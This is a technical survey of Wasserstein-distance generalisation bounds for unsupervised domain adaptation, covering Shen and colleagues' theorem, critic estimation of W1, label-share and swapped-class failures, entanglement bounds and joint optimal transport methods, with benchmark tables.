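The assumption is also restrictive. For example, the space of the widely used Gaussian kernel contains only infinitely differentiable functions, so it excludes the absolute difference between two classifiers if that difference has a corner where they cross. Shen and colleagues instead assume that every classifier in the permitted class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K in the ordinary distance. Any network of linear layers and ReLUs satisfies this for some K, but K then appears in the bound.

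### The theorem for Lipschitz classifiers

Let h(z) be the probability that a classifier h gives to label 1, and let its risk be the average of |h(z) − y|, where y is the true label, 0 or 1. The disagreement between two classifiers h and h′ is the average of |h(z) − h′(z)|, which does not involve labels.

Shen and colleagues first prove a lemma: if h and h′ are both K-Lipschitz, their disagreement changes by at most 2K·W1 between source P and target Q. Between two points z and z′, h changes by at most K‖z − z′‖, and so does h′. The gap between them therefore changes by at most the sum of the two:

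| |h(z) − h′(z)| − |h(z′) − h′(z′)| | ≤ 2K‖z − z′‖.

So |h − h′| is a function with Lipschitz constant 2K, and the basic inequality does the rest.

For the theorem, let h* be the classifier in the class with the smallest sum of source and target risk. That sum is the joint error λ. Writing R_P and R_Q for the two risks,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + E_Q|h − h*|
≤ R_Q(h*) + E_P|h − h*| + 2K·W1
≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(h) + R_P(h*) + 2K·W1
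= R_P(h) + 2K·W1 + λ.

The first and third lines use the triangle inequality at each point, and the second uses the lemma.

The proof needs to compare h with h* because |h − y| may not be Lipschitz where the labels jump. This comparison keeps the labels out of the step that uses W1, but it adds λ to the bound. If the label probabilities were K-Lipschitz and the same in both domains, one could measure risk against them directly and drop λ.

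The bound can be well above the true target risk. Suppose the source is uniform on [−1, 1], the target is uniform on [−0.9, 1.1], and the label is 1 for positive points. Then W1 is 0.1. The best K-Lipschitz classifier rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around the origin, with a risk of 1/(8K) in each domain, so λ = 1/(4K). For K = 1 the bound is 0.125 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.575, while the true target risk is 0.125. A larger K lowers λ but raises 2K·W1, and no choice of K brings their sum below about 0.45.

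*Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (Goyal and Edwards, 2025) shows that the risk in the theorem is the error rate of a classifier that picks its label at random, choosing label 1 with probability h. A classifier that always picks the more likely label can have up to twice that error rate, because |h − y| is at least 0.5 wherever it is wrong. With two equally frequent classes, the theorem therefore guarantees that this second classifier does better than coin-flipping only if the right-hand side of the bound is below 0.25. Goyal and Edwards also point out that λ is at least 1 when source and target have no labels in common, which makes the bound vacuous.

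### Three networks

The method trains an encoder, a classifier and a critic. The critic is a network f that estimates W1 through Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Training maximizes the gap between its average outputs on source and target representations. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced such critics in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) to compare real images with those from a generator network that learns to imitate them.

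Without a limit on its slope, a critic could make the gap arbitrarily large. The original remedy was to clip every weight to a small interval, which gives the critic some Lipschitz constant, but an unknown one. Shen and colleagues use the gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It subtracts from the gap

10·(‖∇f(z)‖ − 1)²,

averaged over source representations, target representations and random points on the lines between them. The penalty aims for a slope of exactly 1 because the best critic has that slope along the lines on which mass travels. These lines are unknown, so the penalty uses lines between randomly paired points.

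Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target examples, and encode them.
2. Update the critic five times to raise the gap minus the penalty.
3. Update the classifier once to reduce its cross-entropy on the source labels.
4. Update the encoder once to reduce the same cross-entropy plus a weighted multiple of the gap, with the penalty switched off.

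The main competitor with a similar design was the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. It also trains the encoder against a second network, but one that classifies each representation as source or target. If this classifier separates the two perfectly, moving a representation slightly hardly changes the classifier's loss, so the encoder receives almost no gradient. A good Wasserstein critic still has a slope of 1 in this case, so the encoder can keep learning. Shen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with this problem, on which DANN failed and their method classified the target correctly. They describe the experiment as rather restrictive.

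The gradient penalty applies only to the critic, which measures the distance and is not used after training. Neither the penalty nor any other term in the training objective limits K, the Lipschitz constant of the classifier. The encoder can therefore use the rescaling from the first section to lower the critic's estimate without changing K·W1 or any prediction.

### Results from 2017

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two standard benchmarks of the time. The Amazon benchmark contains reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A classifier learns to tell whether reviews of one product type are positive and is then tested on another type, which gives twelve tasks. Office-Caltech also has twelve tasks, with ten kinds of objects photographed in four settings. The networks were tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 500 units for the reviews and two hidden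 layers on top of features from an older image network for the photographs.

| Mean accuracy over twelve tasks | Amazon reviews | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.84% | 85.44% |
| DANN | 80.74% | 87.67% |
| MMD | 81.22% | 92.03% |
| CORAL (matches covariances) | 82.16% | 90.76% |
| Shen and colleagues | 82.43% | 92.74% |

Adaptation clearly helped. The gain on the reviews was largest where the products differ most. Accuracy rose from 75.23% to 83.28% from books to electronics, but only from 85.92% to 86.29% from kitchen appliances to electronics. The ranking of the adaptation methods is less certain. The new method came first on ten of the twelve review tasks, but its average lead over CORAL was 0.27 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points even when measured on all of a domain's roughly 6,000 reviews, although methods tested on the same reviews share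 some of that noise. In the smallest Office-Caltech domain, which has 157 images, one image changes accuracy by 0.6 points. The lead was larger on spam filtering, where the method averaged 89.90% over three private inboxes, compared with 87.00% for MMD and 75.63% without adaptation.

These are the best results each method achieved in a search over its settings. This treats the methods alike, but choosing settings by target accuracy requires target labels, which a developer in this situation does not have.

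### What the theorem guarantees for a learned encoder

The theorem holds for two fixed distributions, but the method keeps changing the distributions of the representations. Applying the theorem to the inputs instead, with h as the whole network including the encoder, makes W1 a property of the data, so bringing the representations together does not reduce it.

The more useful option is to apply the theorem to the representations. The proof works for any pair of distributions, so the bound holds for every encoder, with its own W1, K and λ. Training reduces the source risk and an estimate of W1, but does not control K or λ. Nobody can measure λ without target labels, and it can grow while W1 shrinks because, as Redko and colleagues had already warned, transport may carry positive source examples onto negative target examples.

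K is different because the developers could have measured it. Shen and colleagues argue only that it "will not be too large", since developers usually regularise weights. In the review network, the classifier is a single linear layer followed by a softmax over two labels. Its K is therefore at most a quarter of the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors, which takes one line of code to compute. Training with cross-entropy can also increase K, because once the classifier gets every source example right, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further.

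The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Office-Caltech, since it covers two classes and the benchmark has ten. Wang and Mao (2022) later removed this restriction in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which proves the same kind of bound for any symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality and is Lipschitz when it compares two classifiers. However, cross-entropy, the loss the method minimises, is not symmetric.

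### Whether critics measure W1

Even a developer who knew K would need a reliable value for W1. An imperfect critic that respects the limit on its slope underestimates W1, which is a problem because an upper bound on the risk requires an overestimate. The critic can also overestimate W1, because the gradient penalty discourages steep slopes only at sampled points and the critic may be too steep elsewhere.

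*Wasserstein GAN* describes the critic's loss as an estimate of W1 "up to constant factors" and reports that it fell as the generated images improved. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested the accuracy of such estimates in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They solved the transport problem exactly between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs each, which gave W1 = 41.21. Then they trained a critic with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates and divided its gap by the steepest slope they observed. This estimate was about ten times too small for every penalty weight, learning rate and architecture they tried. Such an error would also make 2K·W1 about ten times too small. The critic's task was easier here than in domain adaptation, where the encoder changes after every five critic updates.

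Even with points in a plane, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's normalised estimate, so high dimension is not the only cause of the gap.

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, compared ten neural methods for computing W1 on continuous distributions whose true W1 they knew by construction. They chose a function u with Lipschitz constant 1 and moved each point along a line on which u falls with slope 1. The average distance moved then equals the fall in the expected value of u, so by duality both equal W1. In high dimensions, none of the methods computed W1 accurately, and some estimates were too high and others too low.

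The critics estimated the direction of the gradient much better. On images of faces, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients was above 0.9 for critics with a gradient penalty, where 1 means the same direction. The encoder uses only the gradient, which indicates where each representation should move, and not the value of the gap. A critic can therefore be good enough to train an encoder and still be useless for evaluating the theorem. Spectral normalisation does guarantee a limit on the critic's slope, but it recovered the direction less well than the gradient penalty. Korotin and colleagues suspect that it too severely restricts which functions the network can represent.

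More accurate estimates don't necessarily train better models either. One alternative to a Lipschitz constraint is the c-transform. For any collection charge f set by the haulier in the first section, it computes the highest delivery charge that the price limit permits. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) found in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* that the c-transform estimates W1 from samples more accurately but does not perform best in generating data. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on faces and got blurry images from the c-transform and realistic ones from the gradient penalty. They attribute the success of these generators to regularising the critic. Part of their argument is that distances between pixels measure similarity poorly, which applies less to learned representations.

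### The sampling terms

Redko et al. and Shen et al. both extend their bounds to finite samples, with sampling terms that fall as 1/√N for N examples. This rate is too optimistic, because the concentration theorem behind it requires N to be at least of order ε^−(d+2), where ε is the error and d the dimension. If ε is of order 1/√N, the requirement becomes N ≥ N^((d+2)/2), up to constants, which fails for large N in any dimension. Both papers state the requirement with the failure probability δ in place of ε, which hides the conflict.

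The error in estimating W1 from N samples in d dimensions generally shrinks as N^(−1/d). Stanczuk and colleagues computed W1 between pairs of samples drawn from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10,000 points, they estimate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points. They chose 20 dimensions because photographs in common benchmarks seem to vary in about that many ways, despite having thousands of pixels.

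This error is at least in the safe direction for an upper bound. The exact W1 between two samples is on average at least as large as the true W1, because the best critic also fits the samples' random differences. A developer could therefore freeze the encoder, compute the exact W1 between held-out representations from the two domains and multiply it by a measured K. The result would be conservative on average but probably far too large, because Korotin and colleagues found that exact solutions on batches grossly overestimate W1 in high dimensions.

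### Later comparisons

On newer benchmarks, Shen and colleagues' method no longer performed best. Wang and Mao report the following averages for two sets of digit-recognition tasks. In the first set, a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits is tested on rotated ones. In the second, it is trained on one of three digit collections and tested on another.

| Mean accuracy | Rotated digits | Three digit collections |
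|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.4% | 64.6% |
| CORAL | 58.7% | 80.2% |
| DANN | 61.3% | 84.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| MMD | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| KL | 86.4% | 96.0% |

The last method trains the encoder to reduce the KL divergence between source and target representations. It scores more than 20 points higher than Shen and colleagues' method on both sets, a large margin even if its developers, who reported the figures, tuned it more carefully.

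Minimising KL worked far better even though the KL bound is looser, which is evidence against the view that a tighter bound makes a better training objective. If all representations lie in a region of diameter D, W1 is at most D·√(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small W1, but the reverse is not true. Wang and Mao say KL worked better because it is usually easier and more stable to minimise than the alternatives.

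They also tried ordinary training on source data alone, with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. This penalty does not involve a critic. On the three collections of digits, this method reached 77.5%, about five points more than aligning the representations with W1.

Goyal and Edwards use W1 with features from a fixed, pretrained image network and no critic. They solve a linear programme to find the mixture of source classes closest to the target in W1. They then train a classifier on the reweighted source and fine-tune it on a few labelled target examples. In their tests on seven datasets, this gave a higher average accuracy than six other transfer-learning methods. Because the features stay fixed during class selection, the programme cannot reduce W1 by shrinking the features.

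## Why matching the overall distributions can fail

Suppose each domain has half its examples in class A and half in class B. An encoder puts class A at z = 0 and class B at z = 1 on the source, and swaps the two positions on the target. Both domains then have half their mass at each point, so W1 is zero. Whatever label a head gives to either point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. A head that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target example wrong, as with the sign-flipping encoder in the first section.

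The theorem of Shen and colleagues still holds here. The source risk and W1 are zero and the joint error λ is 1, so the bound on the target risk is 1, which is correct but useless. Only λ reflects the failure, and nobody can measure λ without target labels.

### Encoders that create the conflict

An encoder can create this conflict even when the original data have none. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example with one-dimensional inputs. The source is uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −0.5, and the target is uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so λ = 0 for the inputs. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs makes both sets of representations uniform on [0, 1], but label 1 is then in the upper half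 for the source and the lower half for the target. This reduces W1 from 2 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1.

Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant would not prevent this. There are no data between 0 and 1, so the encoder can descend from 1 to 0 there with slope −1 and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The encoder |x − 0.5| has the same constant and also aligns the domains perfectly, but it puts label 1 in the lower half for both domains, so λ stays at 0. Both encoders allow a head with no source errors. Without target labels, a developer therefore can't tell which encoder leads to a target error of 0 and which leads to a target error of 1.

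*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that λ can be large even if a large network trained on labels from both domains would do well on both. Such a network's performance reflects the smallest joint error over all encoders and heads. The λ in the bound is the smallest joint error over heads alone, after training has fixed the encoder, so it is at least as large and may be much larger.

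Zhao and colleagues give a related bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' true label probabilities at the same point. This term does not depend on which heads the developer permits, and it is zero if labels depend on inputs in the same way in both domains. But an encoder that merges different inputs can make labels depend on representations differently in each domain. In the example above, one rule gives the correct label for every input, yet the term is 1 after encoding.

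### A minimum error when label shares differ

If the two domains contain the classes in different proportions, close alignment makes errors unavoidable. The Lipschitz argument from the first section is enough to prove it. Let p_S and p_T be the shares of label 1 on the source and target, and let h be a head with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L. The average of h on the source differs from p_S by at most the source error, and its average on the target differs from p_T by at most the target error. The two averages of h differ from each other by at most L·W1. By the triangle inequality,

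source error + target error ≥ |p_S − p_T| − L·W1.

With shares of 0.5 and 0.8 and L·W1 = 0.05, the source and target errors add up to at least 0.25. With perfect alignment (W1 = 0), they add up to at least 0.3. A head can have zero error in both domains only if L·W1 is at least 0.3, so reducing W1 or L until their product falls below 0.3 forces some error in at least one domain.

Zhao and colleagues had proved a lower bound of this type for heads that output a definite label:

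source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence, with logarithms to base 2) between the two label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between the two representation distributions. The bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. The proof similarly uses the facts that applying a head to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, and that in each domain the distance between the true and predicted label distributions is at most the square root of the error.

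For shares of 0.5 and 0.8 and perfect alignment, this bound is only 0.037, compared with 0.3 from the Lipschitz argument. But it doesn't need L, so it also covers heads that jump from one label to the other when W1 is not zero. When the representations don't overlap, d_Z is at its maximum and the bound gives no information.

Both lower bounds depend only on the distributions of z, so they still apply when the two domains have separate encoders. If the label shares are equal and the classes are swapped, both bounds are zero even though the errors add up to 1.

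Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit collections with different label shares. On all four tasks, target accuracy rose in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the lower bound but could have other causes. In *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of label shares more directly. They removed the difference in shares by sampling all classes equally often, which requires target labels, and then aligned the domains with a Wasserstein distance. Balancing raised target accuracy from 83.3% to 95.3% for transfer from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, and from 84.7% to 91.4% between two collections of handwritten digits.

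### Covering the target instead of matching it

Suppose label 0 is at z = 0 and label 1 is at z = 1 in both domains, and only the share of label 1 differs, again 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. The head h(z) = z classifies every example correctly. But W1 is 0.3, so with K = 1 the bound of Shen and colleagues is 0.6. An encoder can reduce W1 to zero only by moving some target examples with label 1 to the position of label 0.

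Johansson and colleagues require only that there be enough source data wherever there are target data. Their bound is

target risk ≤ reweighted source risk + M·U + η.

The reweighting multiplies the loss at each z by the ratio of target to source density, wherever the source density is at least a threshold ε. U measures the lack of coverage as the amount by which target mass exceeds source mass where the source density is below ε. M is the largest possible loss. In the example, the weights are 0.4 at z = 0 and 1.6 at z = 1, there are no source errors to reweight, and U and η are both zero. The bound is therefore 0, which equals the true risk.

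The last term, η, is the extra loss on the target due to information the encoder discards. It is the expected loss with the target's labels minus the expected loss with the source's labels at the same representation, averaged over target representations. η is zero if the encoder is invertible and labels depend on inputs in the same way in both domains.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each input has two coordinates and the label depends only on the sign of the second. The coordinates have opposite signs on the source and equal signs on the target. An encoder that keeps only the second coordinate has η = 0. An encoder that keeps only the first also allows perfect predictions on the source, but the same predictor is always wrong on the target, so η = 1. Each coordinate on its own is uniform on [−1, 1] in both domains, so W1 is zero for both encoders.

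Measuring η requires target labels, as measuring λ does. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that nearly invertible encoders keep η small, which would justify training the network to reconstruct its inputs. But an encoder improves coverage by discarding differences between the domains, such as the backgrounds of photographs, and an invertible encoder cannot do this.

Coverage is also a strong requirement. In one standard benchmark, the source is plain handwritten digits and the target is similar digits over colour photographs, so the source inputs cover essentially none of the target. Even so, Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of more than 55% accuracy from source training alone and more than 80% with unlabelled target data, compared with more than 95% with target labels. For such cases, they replace M·U with a term that assumes the loss varies smoothly. If the permitted losses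 are bounded and Lipschitz, the result is again a distance similar to W1, but it counts only the regions where source data are sparse.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) builds the weaker requirement into the training objective. The target density at any z may be at most 1 + β times the source density, and exact matching is the special case β = 0. The condition is asymmetric because the source may have any amount of mass where the target has none. If a class has a share of 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target, a perfect model becomes possible at 1 + β = 1.6, the larger of the two target-to-source ratios of class shares.

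A larger β lets source errors contribute more to the target error. The increase is at most β times the source error, or 3 percentage points for β = 0.6 and a source error of 5%. If β is too small, the minimum error returns. For example, if β = 0.2 and the model makes no source errors, it can predict label 1 for at most 60% of the target, so at least 20% of its predictions there are wrong. Choosing β therefore requires some idea of the target's label shares. Wu and colleagues report that relaxed matching gave higher target accuracy than exact matching when the source and target label shares differed, and similar accuracy otherwise.

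Neither proposal solves the problem of swapped classes, because there the source covers the target perfectly and every density ratio is 1.

Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the target while the source kept all ten, and DANN did steadily worse. With photographic backgrounds on the target, DANN helped at first but eventually did no better than training on the source alone. They then froze the DANN encoders and fitted new heads to target labels, and these did almost as well as networks trained entirely on the target. This suggests that the errors arose because the encoders kept the classes apart but put some of them where the source head gave the wrong label. In the extreme case, where the classes are swapped, a head fitted to the target makes no errors even though λ is 1.

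### The entanglement bound

Koç and colleagues replace λ with a term that describes the current model rather than the best possible head. Let f be the whole network, and let the loss ℓ be a distance between a prediction and a label, such as the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. For a source example (x, y) and a target example (x′, y′), applying the triangle inequality twice gives

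ℓ(f(x′), y′) ≤ ℓ(f(x′), f(x)) + ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(y, y′).

This holds on average for any coupling of source and target examples. Choose the coupling in two steps: pair the predictions by the optimal transport plan, then match the labels within each pair of predictions as cheaply as possible. The result is

target risk ≤ source risk + W1(f#P, f#Q) + E(f),

where E(f), the label entanglement, is the average over paired predictions (u, u′) of

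W1(P(y | f = u), Q(y | f = u′)).

With labels 0 and 1 and absolute error, this is the difference between the share of label 1 among source examples with prediction u and its share among target examples with prediction u′. For the swapped classes and a perfect source head, every difference is 1, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 1, which equals the target risk.

The bound has no Lipschitz constant because W1 compares predictions, using the loss as the distance. An encoder therefore cannot lower this W1 by shrinking z.

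Training can reduce the source risk and W1, but computing the entanglement E(f) or its gradient requires the target labels. Reducing W1 can also increase E(f). Suppose there are two equally frequent classes, and the model is always right on the source but predicts 0.5 for every target input. W1, E(f) and the target risk are then all 0.5. To match the source, training must move half of the target predictions to 0 and the other half to 1. If it moves every prediction to the correct label, E(f) and the target risk fall to 0. If it moves every prediction to the wrong label, both rise to 1. W1 falls to 0 in either case, so the training objective is the same for both solutions.

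Even a developer who had the target labels could increase the target risk by minimising the full bound. Koç and colleagues prove that the bound is never smaller than W1 between the two label distributions. In the example with correctly placed classes and shares of 0.5 and 0.8, the perfect model has a bound of 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Moving 30% of the target onto the wrong class lowers the bound to 0.3 but raises the true target risk from 0 to 0.3.

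The experiments used small networks on digits, yearbook portraits and everyday images. The portrait task was to tell boys from girls, with photographs from before 1974 as the source and later ones as the target. Koç and colleagues trained with the Wasserstein-2 distance for computational reasons. Switching to W1 gave somewhat lower accuracy in the three settings they compared. The table below uses Euclidean distance as the loss, and its last column is the sum of the previous two.

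| Source → target | Target risk | Source risk + distance | Entanglement | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → another collection, convolutional network | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| The same, fully connected network | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Digits → digits on photographs | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
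| Older → newer portraits | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Clear images → fog, frost and snow | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.35 |

The full bound held in every row and was between 1.2 and 2.1 times the target risk, which is tight for this field. But the part that a developer can compute without target labels was below the target risk in five of the six rows. For the portraits, that part was 0.11, while the target risk was 0.29.

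Unequal label shares can't explain all of this. Entanglement was also high for the digits on photographs and the images with fog, frost and snow, where the label shares were equal. On the weather images, target accuracy was 9.7%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network reached 87.2% when Koç and colleagues trained it on labels from both domains. A good joint solution therefore existed, as the argument for ignoring λ requires, but alignment did not find it.

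Alignment can also help a great deal. In a separate comparison with cross-entropy as the loss, DANN raised accuracy on the digits with photographic backgrounds from 47.5% to 79.1%. With the same network architecture, DANN lowered accuracy between house numbers and handwritten digits from 64.9% to 10.3%.

Koç and colleagues found that entanglement was high where target accuracy was low, and they consider it a good tool for explaining the performance of adaptation methods. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the triangle inequality also gives a bound in the other direction: entanglement is at most the target risk plus the source risk plus W1. When training has made the source risk and W1 small, entanglement and target risk must be nearly equal, whatever caused the errors. Entanglement is also more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because anyone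 with enough target labels to estimate it can measure the target error directly. With 400 labelled examples, the standard error of that measurement is at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Matching class by class with guessed labels

One remedy is to match each source class with the same class in the target. A second bound from Koç and colleagues supports this. It replaces W1 between predictions with W1 between label distributions, and E(f) with the average distance between predictions for paired labels. If both domains have the same label shares and the same distribution of predictions within each class, both terms are zero and the target risk is at most the source risk.

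Koç and colleagues tested class-by-class matching with the true target labels. In the first five rows of the table, its target accuracy was between 87% and 95%, compared with 65% to 92% for overall matching. On the images with fog, frost and snow, its accuracy was only 9.9%, so even correct labels don't ensure that training finds a good solution.

In practice, the target labels are missing, so methods often substitute the model's own predictions. Courty, Habrard and colleagues do this in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (2017), where they transport inputs and labels together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls invariant representations "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching within classes. Koç and colleagues object that a developer cannot in general satisfy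 the assumption behind that proposal without target labels.

If guesses replace the true target labels in the entanglement bound, the triangle inequality adds the average distance between the guesses and the true labels to the bound. When the model makes its own guesses, this term is essentially the target risk, which the bound was supposed to limit, so the reasoning is circular. For example, when the classes are swapped, the source head guesses A for every target example at z = 0, because that is where class A is on the source. The guessed entanglement is then 0 and every class appears to match, even though every guess is wrong.

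Guessed labels work when the initial model is mostly right. Suppose the source classes are at 0 and 1 with equal shares, the head puts its threshold at 0.5, and the target classes are at 0.2 and 1.2 with shares of 0.2 and 0.8. All guesses are correct, so class-by-class matching moves each target class onto its source class. The remaining W1 of 0.3 comes only from the difference in shares and causes no errors. Matching the overall distributions instead would force the model to misclassify 30% of the target.

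Guessed labels are not always the safer choice. If the target classes are at 0.6 and 1.6 instead, the model guesses label 1 for everything, so class-by-class matching pulls both target classes towards 1. With equal shares, overall matching could solve this problem by shifting the whole target by 0.6.

Matching classes by their guessed labels is especially unreliable for rare classes. Suppose 5% of the target belongs to a rare class, and the model recognises all of it but also assigns 10% of the common class to the rare one. The overall error is only 9.5%, yet about two thirds of the examples labelled as rare are wrong. Matching that group to the source's rare class mostly moves common examples towards the rare class, so the model will give them the same wrong label in the next round.

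## Moving inputs and labels together

When two classes swap places, W1 between the overall distributions is zero because every source representation has a target counterpart at the same position. One remedy is to transport pairs (z, y) of a representation and its label, so that changing a label also costs something. With labels 0 and 1, let the cost of turning (z, y) into (z′, y′) be

α‖z − z′‖ + |y − y′|.

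In the swapped example, a plan can leave each pair in place and change its label, at a cost of 1, or move it to the other position, at a cost of α. The joint distance is therefore the smaller of α and 1.

This distance gives a bound without the joint error λ. If the head has Lipschitz constant α, its absolute error |h(z) − y| changes by at most α‖z − z′‖ + |y − y′| between the pairs (z, y) and (z′, y′). By the argument from the first section, the risk changes by at most the joint distance. A head with no source errors must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, so α is at least 1 and the bound on its target risk is 1, which is correct. But computing the joint distance requires the target labels.

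### Predictions in place of target labels

Courty and colleagues replace each missing target label with the prediction f(x′) of the model they are training. Their method, joint distribution optimal transport (JDOT), looks for the model f and the coupling that together minimise the average of

α·d(x, x′) + ℓ(y, f(x′))

over paired source and target examples, plus a penalty against overfitting. Here d measures the distance between inputs, which can be raw data or features from a fixed network.

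Training alternates between two steps. With f fixed, finding the coupling is an ordinary transport problem. With the coupling fixed, f learns to predict the source labels that the coupling sends to each target input. For squared error, this means regressing on the average of those labels. Suppose the source has half its mass at 0 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1, while the target has 20% of its mass at 0.2 and 80% at 1.2. Under the coupling that moves the inputs least, the 80% at 1.2 consists of 50% with label 1 and 30% with label 0, so f learns to predict 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 there.

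Courty and colleagues show that any limit point of this process is a critical point of the objective, though it may be only a local optimum. On real data, accuracy settled after about ten rounds. In a test with three classes and a target rotated by 45 degrees, values of α between 0.5 and 10 worked best. At 0.1, the label cost dominated and accuracy fell. At 50 and 100, labels had almost no effect and accuracy improved less.

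On the Office-Caltech photographs, JDOT averaged 89.0% accuracy over twelve tasks, compared with 83.9% without adaptation. The best method that transported inputs alone reached 87.0%, and its difference from JDOT was not statistically significant (p = 0.86). JDOT's clearest success was locating a device in a hallway from wifi signals. When the source and target data came from different devices, it was correct more than 98% of the time, at least ten percentage points ahead of every competitor. It was best on only one of the three tasks where the data came from different time periods.

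### Probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness

The guarantee for JDOT compares f with a model f* that has a small joint error. It doesn't require f* to be nearly flat everywhere, only between points that the coupling pairs. This condition is called probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness: for every slope s > 0, the probability over pairs from the coupling that

|f*(x) − f*(x′)| > s·d(x, x′)

is at most φ(s).

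For example, let the source classes be at 0 and 1 and the target classes at 0.2 and 1.2, all with equal shares, and let f* rise linearly from 0 to 1 between 0.2 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.25. But the coupling pairs 0 with 0.2 and 1 with 1.2, and f* has the same value at both points in each pair, so φ(s) is 0 for every s. If the target shares are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, 30% of the mass moves from 0 to 1.2, and f* changes by 1 over that distance. Then φ(s) is 0.3 for slopes below 0.83 and 0 otherwise.

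Let k be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, M the largest difference between two values of f*, and α = k·s. Apart from sampling terms, the theorem is

target risk of f ≤ joint distance + joint error of f* + k·M·φ(s),

where the joint distance uses f's predictions as target labels. The proof first bounds the target risk of f by that of f* plus the average loss between f and f*. This average loss is the risk of f* when f supplies the labels, and transport relates it to the source risk of f*. Pairs that respect the slope s contribute at most their transport cost, and the others add at most k·M each.

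With unequal label shares, the bound for a model that classifies the target perfectly is at least about 0.6, with 0.3 from the difference in label shares and 0.3 from φ. If the target class around 1.2 consists of many distinct points and f is flexible enough, the method may also avoid the first 0.3 by labelling 30% of the target wrongly, which makes the predicted label shares match the source.

In the swapped example, JDOT cannot detect the target error, and neither can other methods that use guessed labels. A model that reproduces the source labels has a joint distance of zero but is wrong on the whole target. The theorem still holds only because the joint error of f* is 1.

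Transporting inputs and labels separately doesn't solve this problem either. Zhan and Zeng (2023), in *To transfer or not transfer*, use the same Lipschitz condition but add a Wasserstein distance between the input distributions to another between the label distributions. If two classes of equal size swap labels between source and target, both distances are zero, because neither distribution depends on which inputs have which labels. The source risk and φ are also zero for a head that is correct on the source. The theorem then bounds the target risk by 0, but the actual risk is 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

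### Covariate shift plus concept shift

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, assume that labelled data are available from both domains and divide the effect of the shift into two parts:

target risk ≤ source risk + L_h·L_out·S_cov + L_lab·S_con.

L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the head. L_out limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and L_lab limits how fast it can change with the label. Both are 1 for absolute error. For cross-entropy with two classes and predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L_out is 100 and L_lab is 4.6.

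The covariate shift S_cov is a slightly modified W1 between the representations:

S_cov = the minimum, over all couplings γ, of E‖z − z′‖ + β·KL(γ, independent pairing).

The KL term favours plans that spread mass over many destinations, and β sets its weight. With β = 0 this is ordinary W1. Let γ* be the best coupling. The concept shift is the average difference in labels between the points that γ* pairs:

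S_con = E over (z, z′) from γ* of W1(P(y | z), Q(y | z′)).

For labels 0 and 1, the inner distance is the difference between the probabilities of label 1 at z in the source and at z′ in the target. Zhao and colleagues' earlier bound compares the two domains' labels at the same point. If the source has no data at that point, its label probability there is arbitrary and impossible to estimate. Chen and Xia's definition uses each domain's label probabilities only at points where that domain has data.

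The proof couples labelled examples by drawing (z, z′) from γ* and then drawing their labels from the optimal coupling of the two label distributions. The loss differs between the two examples by at most L_h·L_out·‖z − z′‖ + L_lab·|y − y′|, and averaging gives the bound.

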